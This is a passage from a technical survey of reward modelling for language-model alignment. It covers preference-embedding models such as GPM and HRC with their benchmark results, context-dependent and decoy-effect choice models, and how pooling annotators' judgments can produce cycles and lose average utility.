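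The proof of the second half doesn't establish the limitation, because it considers only one choice of vectors for the cycle's responses. It places them evenly around the same circle in every plane and shows that no vector can beat them all. But other vectors could represent the same responses in GPM. The construction in the first half of the proof, for example, uses only two planes, works for a cycle of any length, and can reproduce exactly the same scores within the cycle.

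Rajkumar and colleagues show that for any fixed number of dimensions, some preference patterns need more. But a dominant response adds at most one plane to what the other responses need. HRC's reward is equivalent to an extra plane in which each response has the vector $(r, 1)$. HRC with a two-dimensional embedding is therefore a four-dimensional GPM with one coordinate fixed, apart from the rescaling to length 1. It can represent patterns that a two-dimensional GPM cannot, but a four-dimensional GPM can predict all the same winners. HRC's limit on the reward must also be high enough for the dominant response to outweigh the cyclic part.

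### Learning a cycle and a dominant response

Huang and colleagues tested this case by building cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings, as in the earlier test of GPM, and adding a fourth response that beats the other three on the chosen criteria. Three of the six resulting pairs include the dominant response, and the other three form the cycle.

HRC and a four-dimensional GPM both learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned that the dominant response wins its three pairs but stayed at chance on the rest. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage faster and reached a higher final accuracy, even with only a two-dimensional embedding and a reward. A two-dimensional GPM did not learn the cycle.

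The clock-face argument predicts the two-dimensional GPM's failure, since the model must get at least one of the six pairs wrong. The four-dimensional GPM can represent the whole pattern, so HRC's advantage over it must come from training. A separate reward probably makes the dominant response easier to learn, because the model can raise one number instead of arranging several vectors.

### Results on benchmarks

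The table repeats Huang and colleagues' results for Bradley-Terry and GPM from the previous section and adds HRC, trained on the same comparisons. It gives average scores for the small (2B) and large (8B) language models. For GPM, each column shows the better of its two versions.

| Model | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 | 79.76 | 90.46 |
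| Best GPM | 56.40 | 70.08 | 80.99 | 91.14 |
| HRC, two dimensions plus reward | 57.63 | 70.95 | 82.20 | 91.84 |
| HRC, four dimensions plus reward | 57.12 | 70.67 | 81.78 | 91.99 |

HRC scores highest in every column, leading the best alternative by about 1.2 points with the small language model and 0.85 with the large one. As with GPM, the ability to represent cycles can't directly explain the gain.

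The averages also combine gains and losses. On RewardBench 2 with the large language model, the two-dimensional HRC gained 3.8 points over Bradley-Terry on both factuality and focus (staying on the user's question), but lost 4.4 on mathematics. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on Ties, a category of questions with several equally valid answers, where it scored 74.51 against 73.53 for Bradley-Terry. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so this difference probably comes from a single prompt.

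To find out which parts of the design matter, they removed one part at a time and repeated the RewardBench 2 test.

| Version of HRC | 2B, two dimensions | 2B, four dimensions | 8B, two dimensions | 8B, four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 57.63 | 57.12 | 70.95 | 70.67 |
| No gate | 56.49 | 56.76 | 70.55 | 71.04 |
| No limit on the reward | 57.11 | 57.24 | 70.61 | 70.48 |
| Vectors of any length | 56.84 | 56.78 | 69.98 | 71.25 |

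Three of the twelve reduced versions beat the corresponding full model. One of them, which allows vectors of any length, is the best of all the large models. With the large language model, scores range from 69.98 to 71.25, a wider spread than HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry, so small design changes matter about as much as adding the reward. Still, all eight versions with the small language model and seven of the eight with the large one beat both Bradley-Terry and GPM, which suggests that HRC's advantage is real but small.

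### Does HRC separate ranking from cycles?

HRC's formula has one term for the ranking and an embedding term for cycles, but training doesn't keep the two separate. The embedding term is purely cyclic only if the response vectors for a prompt average to zero. Huang and colleagues argue that this holds if the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Fixing their length at 1 doesn't guarantee an even spread, because they could all point the same way.

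In their own check of a two-dimensional HRC, the average vector had a length of 0.53, well away from zero. If the average is similar for a given prompt, this hidden reward can add or subtract up to 0.53 for each response before the gate scales it, where the largest possible embedding score between two responses is 1. Part of the ranking therefore comes from the embedding term rather than the scalar reward, and the size of that term doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

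A developer can still separate the ranking from the cyclic part after training. For each prompt, they sample a set of responses, average each response's total scores against the others, and treat those averages as the ranking. Whatever remains is the cyclic part for that set. This works equally well for GPM or any other model with skew-symmetric scores.

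## Which kinds of context dependence can these models represent?

Any reward model that takes the prompt as input can represent preferences that change with the prompt, and a developer can add circumstances the prompt doesn't mention to that input. A model that scores the two responses together can also represent preferences that depend on which response the other is compared with, which a scalar reward cannot. No pairwise model can represent the effect of a third response that the judge also sees.

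Researchers use the word "context" for all four of these:

| What the preference depends on | Example | What can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A history lesson suits a lecturer but not a nervous speaker | Any reward that reads the prompt |
| Circumstances the prompt leaves out | The user is a doctor | A reward that also reads a description of them |
| The opposing response | Judges notice only the biggest difference | A model of the pair |
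| Other responses on display | A rude version of B makes B look better | A model of the whole set |

### The prompt

Bradley-Terry can represent preferences that depend on the prompt, because the reward $r(x,y)$ can rank the same responses differently for each prompt. For example, Response C, which recounts the history of public speaking, came last for the nervous speaker but should come first for a second user who is preparing a lecture on that history. The gate in Zhang and colleagues' GPM also depends on the prompt.

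Leaving the prompt out of a preference model can create a cycle that no judge has. Suppose language model X is best at code, Y at poetry and Z at legal questions. If people mostly compare X with Y on code, Y with Z on poetry, and Z with X on legal questions, then in the pooled comparisons X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, even if Bradley-Terry holds for every prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives each language model a Bradley-Terry score that varies with features of the prompt, such as its length or topic. This can remove such cycles, but the scores can't represent a cycle among responses to a single prompt.

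### Circumstances the prompt leaves out

Many prompts don't contain enough information to determine which response is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) gives the example of a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response covering nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while one covering the economics of the pizza industry is better for a student entering a business competition.

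Their solution is to state the missing context and give it to the reward model along with the prompt. They assume that Bradley-Terry holds once the user's intent is known. The model can then make two kinds of error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two responses in the actual context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate. If the model assumes context $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

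The first term is the error the model would make if it were given the context, and the second comes from assuming the wrong context. Suppose the nutrition student's true gap in favour of the nutrition essay is 2. The model would estimate 1.5 with the class as context, but it assumes a business competition and estimates −1. The wrong context accounts for 2.5 of the total error of 3.

To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has the same prompt and responses but two contexts that reverse the preference, so a model that ignores the context gets only half of them right. The context is either a short criterion or a longer scenario. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Mistral RM, on such examples. The last column shows results on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset whose context is a system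 prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model).

| Judge | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| People, 100 examples | 97% | 95% | |

The fine-tuned model had trained on the same kind of data as the first two columns, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

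Models sometimes ignored the context altogether. Even when instructed to give *bad* responses higher ratings, Mistral RM agreed with the original human choices 64.8% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A model that followed the instruction would agree well below 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39.3% of the time and the fine-tuned model 51.8%. Current models may do better, since these date from 2024 or earlier.

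The benefit was much smaller on ordinary human choices. GPT-4 guessed a likely context for each Chatbot Arena conversation, and this raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response the person had chosen, but a context written this way can reveal the choice the model is supposed to predict.

A user's past choices may be a more practical source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each of them would. Without information about the user, the fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of these choices. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 2, 8 or 32 earlier choices, it predicted 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2% respectively. With the user's real profile, it predicted 80.3%.

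Once the context is fixed, each response still has a single reward, so adding context can't produce a cycle. If judges assume different circumstances and nobody records which ones, the average of their choices may not follow Bradley-Terry. The next section covers this problem under pooled judgments.

### The opposing response

People may compare two responses mainly on the features where they differ most. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn this idea into a small change to Bradley-Terry:

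$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in \tau(A,B)} w_i\,(a_i - b_i)\Big).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature $i$ for the two responses, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau(A,B)$ is the set of features that the judge notices. Bower and Balzano choose the $t$ features with the largest variance across the pair, which are those on which the two responses differ most. If $t$ equals the total number of features, the model is Bradley-Terry with a linear reward.

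With $t = 1$, the model can produce a cycle. One example uses the three responses from the discussion of several objectives, with a weight of 0.42 on each feature. Their scores for helpfulness, honesty and brevity are (3, 1, 2) for A, (2, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 3) for C.

| Pair | Helpfulness | Honesty | Brevity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | **−2** | 1 | B wins 70% on honesty |
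| B minus C | 1 | 1 | **−2** | C wins 70% on brevity |
| C minus A | **−2** | 1 | 1 | A wins 70% on helpfulness |

So B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. The judge in the earlier example, who counted the objectives on which each response won, had the opposite cycle. If the judge noticed all three features, every pair would be even.

The model is easy to fit if the features and the selection rule are known, because it is logistic regression on the selected differences. But which features the rule selects depends on their units. Measuring length in words instead of pages makes differences in length numerically much larger, so the modeled judge notices length more often. In an ordinary linear reward, the weights would adjust to the change in units. To use the selection rule, a developer would need features with comparable, meaningful scales, which the numbers inside a language model generally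 don't have.

Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts look. In one set of three districts, A beat B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67%, and A beat C in only 70%, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. A differs from the others mainly in how irregular its outline is, while B and C look similar, so people have to consider more features to choose between those two.

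The training data contained 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs of districts. Of the 48 triples that could be checked, 17 violated strong transitivity and 3 violated moderate transitivity, but none formed a cycle. With about 55 judgments per pair, chance could explain some of the violations.

Ranking districts by the fitted weights on all the features gave an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.35 with seven sets of human rankings, against 0.21 for Bradley-Terry with a linear reward and 0.28 for Bradley-Terry with a small neural network. Since the final ranking comes from a scalar reward, the gain came from a better account of how people make pairwise choices. On a second dataset, in which people compared shoes, the model predicted 67.5% of majority choices on average and Bradley-Terry with a linear reward predicted 68.1%, so assuming that people notice fewer features brought no advantage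 there.

### Tversky's additive-difference model

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a more general way to compare options feature by feature. His additive-difference model computes

$$s(A,B) = \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(a_i) - u_i(b_i)\big),$$

where $u_i$ measures the value of feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference of a given size matters. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of each term. In Tversky's version, the judge prefers A if the sum is positive. A link function can turn the sum into a probability.

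The shape of $\phi$ determines whether cycles are possible. Suppose it raises the size of each difference to a power $p$ and keeps its sign. For the same three responses, the scores for A over B, B over C, and C over A are all equal:

| Power $p$ | Score for each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | All pairs even |
| 3 | 1 − 8 + 1 = −6 | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |

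As $p$ approaches zero, the judge counts the features on which each option wins. As $p$ grows, the largest difference dominates, and the model picks the same winners as the salient-feature model with $t = 1$. The salient-feature model is not additive, because whether one feature counts depends on the differences in the others.

If the feature values can vary freely, Tversky's model is transitive in these cases:

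- **One feature:** always.
- **Two features:** only if $\phi_1(\delta) = \phi_2(k\delta)$ for some positive constant $k$.
- **Three or more features:** only if every $\phi_i$ is linear.

In the two-feature case, the sum is positive exactly when $k\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is positive, so the judge ranks responses by a weighted sum. In the linear case, the score is the difference between two scalar rewards, so the model is Bradley-Terry if the link is logistic. With three or more features, an additive-difference model therefore either reduces to a scalar reward or allows cycles among some possible responses.

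### Other responses on display

Suppose a judge sees A and B, the two pieces of advice for the nervous speaker, and B has the advantage of being shorter. If we add D, which is as short as B but ruder, few judges would choose it, but B may look more attractive next to it. This is a decoy effect. Psychologists have also found a compromise effect, in which extreme options make a middle one more attractive, and a similarity effect, in which an option loses support when a similar one is added.

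A pairwise model gives the same probability for two responses whether or not the judge also saw a third, because it has no input for the third response. This applies to joint models and preference embeddings as well as to Bradley-Terry.

The problem can arise in ordinary RLHF data when developers split a ranking of several responses into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If other responses in the ranking influenced the order of A and B, the separate pairs no longer show which ones did.

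Plackett-Luce, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, doesn't solve the problem. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

Adding D changes the denominator of every response's first-choice probability by the same amount, so A's odds against B remain $e^{r_A - r_B}$. This property is Luce's axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, judges pick A first 2.72 times as often as B, whether or not C is an option.

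*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented drinks market to show how this can fail. Customers offered Coke and 7-Up choose each equally often. When Pepsi is also on sale, nearly everyone who wants a cola chooses Pepsi, and the shares are 49% Pepsi, 1% Coke and 50% 7-Up. Coke's odds against 7-Up fall from 1:1 to 1:50.

Thurstone's general model can produce similarity effects because two similar options can have correlated noise. But if the utilities of A and B stay the same, no random utility model can produce a strong decoy effect, in which adding a third option D increases the share of judges who choose B. B must still have a higher utility than A to be chosen from all three, so adding D cannot increase B's share.

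### A model of the whole set

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let every option on display affect the appeal of every other. If $S$ is the set the judge sees, their context-dependent model is

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{g(A,S)}}{\sum_{B \in S} e^{g(B,S)}}, \qquad g(A,S) = \sum_{C \in S,\; C \ne A} u_{AC}.$$

$u_{AC}$ is the effect of C's presence on A's appeal. Adding D to a set changes the log-odds of A against B by $u_{AD} - u_{BD}$. Suppose judges who see only A and B choose A 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. If D raises B's appeal by 0.8 more than it raises A's, the log-odds fall to −0.39, and 40% of the judges who pick A or B now pick A.

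For ten responses, this model has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 for Bradley-Terry and 4,097 for a model with no restrictions on how choices vary between sets. It can match any pattern of choices among three responses, but with more than three it can't represent an effect that appears only when two particular responses are shown together, because it adds up their separate effects.

### Why pairwise data cannot reveal the effect

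When the judge sees only A and B, the log-odds are $u_{AB} - u_{BA}$. Adding the same number to both terms leaves every pairwise rate unchanged but can completely change choices from larger sets. Each row below fits the same pairwise data perfectly:

| Model | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | A chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 11% | 11% | 50% | 6% |
| Context-dependent, $u_{AB} = -u_{BA}$ for every pair | 11% | 11% | 50% | 2% |
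| Context-dependent, Seshadri and colleagues' example | 11% | 11% | 50% | 80% |

More pairwise judgments would not help to choose between these models. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size are never enough to identify the parameters. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, provided that at least one size is neither two nor the total number of options. For ten responses, all 45 pairs and all 120 triples would be enough, although fewer sets may suffice.

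The model can also use two short vectors for each option instead of a full table of effects. Restricted to pairs, this version is the blade-chest model, the earlier form of preference embedding. A preference embedding fitted to pairs therefore extends naturally to larger sets, but the pairwise data don't determine what it should predict for those sets.

Seshadri and colleagues tested the context-dependent model on surveys of travel around San Francisco, which contain 5,029 choices for commuting and 3,157 for shopping trips. It predicted held-out choices better than a model with fixed utilities, and a statistical test strongly rejected the independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, the surveys did not assign options at random, and people who can drive to work may differ from those who can't, so part of the apparent context effect may reflect differences between people. The context-dependent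 model also outperformed mixtures of fixed-utility models, which can capture some of these differences.

### Neural versions

A table of context effects for known options can't be used for new responses. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, therefore learn these effects from the options' features, and later models use neural networks.

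DeepHalo turns each option's features into a vector, averages information from all the options on display, and uses the average to adjust each vector. It then repeats the averaging and adjustment. In the basic version, one round captures the effects of single options on each other, two rounds add the effects of pairs of options, and so on, so the designer can limit the complexity of the effects by choosing the number of rounds.

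Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 81,086 travel choices in London and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia to compare it with models that ignore the rest of the set. The table gives the average loss on held-out choices, where lower is better.

| Data | Linear fixed utilities | RUMnet, a neural model without set effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| London travel | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotels | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.526 |

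In the London data, most of the improvement over linear utilities came from a more flexible model of each option, and only about a fifth came with set effects. For hotels, about half came with set effects. Simple effects also seem to capture much of the context dependence. On the San Francisco shopping trips, a version limited to the effects of single options and pairs fit the training data almost as well as the unrestricted version, with a loss of 1.5339 compared with 1.5331.

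The same approach could work for language models if a reward model took all the displayed responses as input and scored each one. Its training data would have to record the full set the judge saw and include varied sets.

### Do these effects occur in feedback on language models?

There is little direct evidence from people who judge chatbot answers. Recent tests mostly use language models as judges.

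*Pairwise or Pointwise?* comes closest to the preference data used in RLHF. Llama 3 models ranked three responses from UltraFeedback, and the researchers then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response came last in the input, the order reversed in 10.5% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with the 70-billion-parameter model. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Because position had such a large effect, some reversals may reflect the layout of the input rather than a real comparison with the third response. Others may be close calls that any change would reverse.

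*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. Adding an option typically shifted the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52, which was 1.2 to 3 times the variation between identical runs. A shift of 0.52 would turn a 50–50 choice between the two into 63–37. The shift occurred even when the new option received at most 0.1% of the probability. Scoring each option separately removed the effect but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. The questions had right answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences.

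*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a language model answering a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the option "not at all important", which had almost no support, could lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%.

A reward model's ranking of two responses can also depend on a third, even when the judges' preferences between the two don't. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF on synthetic comparisons of two responses favoured the one that most judges preferred. Adding comparisons with a third response reversed the result. The same problem arose in the three-player game, where Bradley-Terry ranked players by their average win rate. A model that fits each pair separately avoids it.

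The nearest human evidence comes from the legislative districts. People both compared and ranked 20 of the pairs. In four of these, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually came lower when people ranked larger sets. To test for the same effect in chatbot answers, a developer could show judges the same two responses alongside different third responses, chosen at random. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds, would take roughly 1,600 choices between the two main responses for each third response.

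## What happens when many people's judgments are pooled?

Pooling the judgments of people who are each consistent can produce preferences that no scalar reward can represent, including cycles, but the strongest cycles are possible only if some individuals are themselves inconsistent. Even a reward that fits the pooled data perfectly may not show which response people value most on average.

### A cyclic majority from three consistent people

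Suppose three annotators rank the same three responses:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each preference rate is two thirds, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. When a developer splits several people's rankings into pairs and pools them, the pooled data can contain a cycle even though no single ranking can.

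Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, each with a strict ranking of all $n$ responses. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. A similar result holds when some responses are better than others, provided that each annotator builds a ranking by Plackett-Luce's series of choices and all the strengths lie within a fixed range.

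The number of annotators is fixed in this theorem, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool. A larger pool can remove the cycles. Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so an unlimited pool of these annotators would have no cycles. The theorem's cycles arise by chance because the panel is small, and a single cycle anywhere among the responses is enough to count. With three annotators, three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18.

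### Averaging two Bradley-Terry annotators

Annotators don't always make the same choices. Even if each one follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent their pooled choices, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

Pooling the judgments of just two annotators can produce preference rates that Bradley-Terry cannot represent, even if each annotator follows the model. Suppose one annotator has rewards of 4.4, 2.2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other is indifferent. The first prefers A to B 90% of the time and the second 50%, so the pooled rate is 70%. The pooled rate for B over C is also 70%. Given these two rates, Bradley-Terry requires 84.5% for A over C, but the pooled rate is 74%. These pooled rates are almost the same as those in the running example.

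Two groups of unequal size can produce a cycle. Suppose 40% of annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 60% have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Preference | Smaller group | Larger group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 26.9% | 51.4% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 26.9% | 51.4% |
| C over A | 1.8% | 88.1% | 53.6% |

The smaller group's preferences are twice as strong, which is enough to outweigh the larger group when the choice is between A and B or between B and C. Between A and C, both groups choose their favourite nearly every time, so the larger group wins. This could not happen if the groups were the same size, because the response with the higher total reward would always win more than half the time.

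Pooled judgments can follow Bradley-Terry even when annotators disagree. Sun and Shen describe a case in which each annotator adds a personal bias to the difference between two rewards and then picks the winner without any further randomness. If the biases follow a standard logistic distribution for every pair, the pooled choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Differences between people then replace the random noise in the usual interpretation.

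### What consistent people can produce together

Take the three preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A. Anyone with a consistent ranking holds at least one of them and at most two. In any population of such people, the three rates therefore satisfy

$$1 \;\le\; P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \;\le\; 2.$$

If each person ranks responses A, B and C without ties, the shares of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to between 1 and 2. The sum equals 1 plus the share of people who hold one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example (A>B>C, B>C>A or C>A>B). For three responses, any set of preference rates that satisfies this condition can come from some population. With six or more responses, checking every set of three is not enough to show that such a population exists.

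In the running example, A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time. The sum stays within 2 only if C beats A at most 60% of the time, meaning A beats C at least 40% of the time. Only one population reaches this limit: 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C; 30% rank them B, C, A; and 30% rank them C, A, B. If A beats C only 30% of the time, the sum is 2.1, and no population of consistent rankers can produce the data, although a preference embedding can represent the data with three vectors 120 degrees apart.

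| Model | How often A can beat C, if the other rates are 70% |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Exactly 84.5% |
| Scalar reward with any increasing link | More than 70% |
| Thurstone's model with unequal or correlated noise | At least 70% |
| Any population of consistent rankers | At least 40% |
| Preference embedding | Any rate above 0% and below 100% |

A mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators can come as close to 40% as we like if each annotator gives the responses rewards that are far enough apart. It never reaches 40%, because each annotator always has some chance of picking the response they rate lower.

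If reliable data show a sum above 2, some individuals must have inconsistent preferences. One of them might, for example, judge by counting the objectives on which each response wins. This conclusion holds only if the same population judges all three pairs. If one group judges A against B and another judges B against C, the sum can exceed 2 even when every person is consistent.

### Random utility models and strong transitivity

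The same limits apply to every random utility model. Each random draw gives every response a utility, which produces a ranking of the responses. The model is therefore equivalent to a population of rankers, whether the randomness comes from different people or from one person's changing impressions.

Random utility models can violate strong stochastic transitivity, although people sometimes state that all of them satisfy it. For example, picking one of Condorcet's three annotators at random gives a random utility model that violates even weak transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity does hold if the noise is independent and identically distributed across responses, because the preference probability then depends only on the gap between two average utilities, as in the link models described earlier.

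The assumption that noise is independent across responses and has the same spread for each is much less plausible for differences between people than for slips of attention. Someone who likes one short answer more than most people do will probably like other short answers more too, so the noise is correlated. People's utilities also vary more for a controversial response than for a bland one.

### What one reward recovers from a divided population

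*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies preferences that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry still ranks responses by their average win rate, as in the three-player game. In voting theory, this average is called the Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each response.

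Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. If each person always picks the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 20% of the students have low incomes and gain 20 units of utility from information about a grant, while the other 80% gain 1 unit from seeing something else. The grant information has an average utility of 4, compared with 0.8 for the alternative, but it wins only 20% of comparisons.

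A majority can also favour a response that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader with these rewards for summaries:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first.

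The ranking can also change with the choice of comparisons. In another of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about two responses. Raising the share of comparisons against a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the first two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects when they estimated rewards from a survey of 5,101 Americans about electric cars. Borda count favoured an answer that none of the three political groups ranked first, and a moderate change in the mix of alternatives produced a different winner. The rewards came from a model of the survey answers, so they are only estimates of how strongly people felt.

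Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, they can help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last.

### Can reward learning still follow the majority?

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Bradley-Terry can fail to rank it first, as the three-player game showed. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this failure disappears under a common way of collecting data. If every possible pair of responses gets a label from exactly one annotator, reward learning ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. If those labels also form a consistent ranking, reward learning recovers the whole ranking.

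Each recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of opponents it beats. A response that beats every opponent therefore has the highest possible average.

However, the "majority" in this result is the single person who labelled the pair. In the three-player game, player 1 is a 55% favourite in each comparison, so with one independent result per pair it wins both only 30% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the reward is consistent with the recorded labels, but those labels may not reflect the wider population.

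When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with one majority label before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. If every annotator provides a complete ranking, this rule satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. The guarantee requires a reward that can take any value for each response, unlike Ge and colleagues' linear rewards. The method also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so it discards even the limited evidence about strength of preference that the rates contain.

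### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the user prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_A - u_B))$. The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

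$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

An example with $\kappa = 5$ shows why. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from everything else. The other 80% get 0 from A and about 0.1 from every other response. The smaller group's strong preference exactly balances the larger group's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which response is A. With many responses, a method can do little better than guess, so A's average utility is about 2.5 times what the method can expect to achieve.

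In this example, Bradley-Terry fits the pooled preferences perfectly with equal rewards, and every cycle sum is zero. So a good fit isn't evidence that the reward measures average utility. A more expressive pairwise model wouldn't help, because it would learn the same 50% rates.

Nash learning, a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats on average, has a distortion of exactly $D(\kappa)$. RLHF can do worse, but its distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$ if the policy can move any distance from the reference policy.

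| $\kappa$ | Choice rate for a utility gap of 1 | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Suppose $\kappa = 10$ and one person in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Everyone else gets 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C. Almost all comparisons are between C and either A or B. A and B both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, RLHF trains the policy to produce B rather than A, even though B's average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

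This is a worst case that depends on tiny differences between near-unanimous rates and on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of responses match.

### Models that keep annotators apart

A developer who knows which annotator made each judgment can model the differences between them. The simplest approach, described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), gives annotator $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$:

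$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_u (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

An unreliable annotator has a low $\gamma_u$ and so has less influence on the rewards. If every $\gamma_u$ is positive, all the annotators share one ranking. The pooled probability is then an increasing function of the reward gap, so the pooled model is a scalar reward model with a different link function. It can't represent real disagreement about which response is better.

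A mixture model gives each type of annotator its own rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k w_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big),$$

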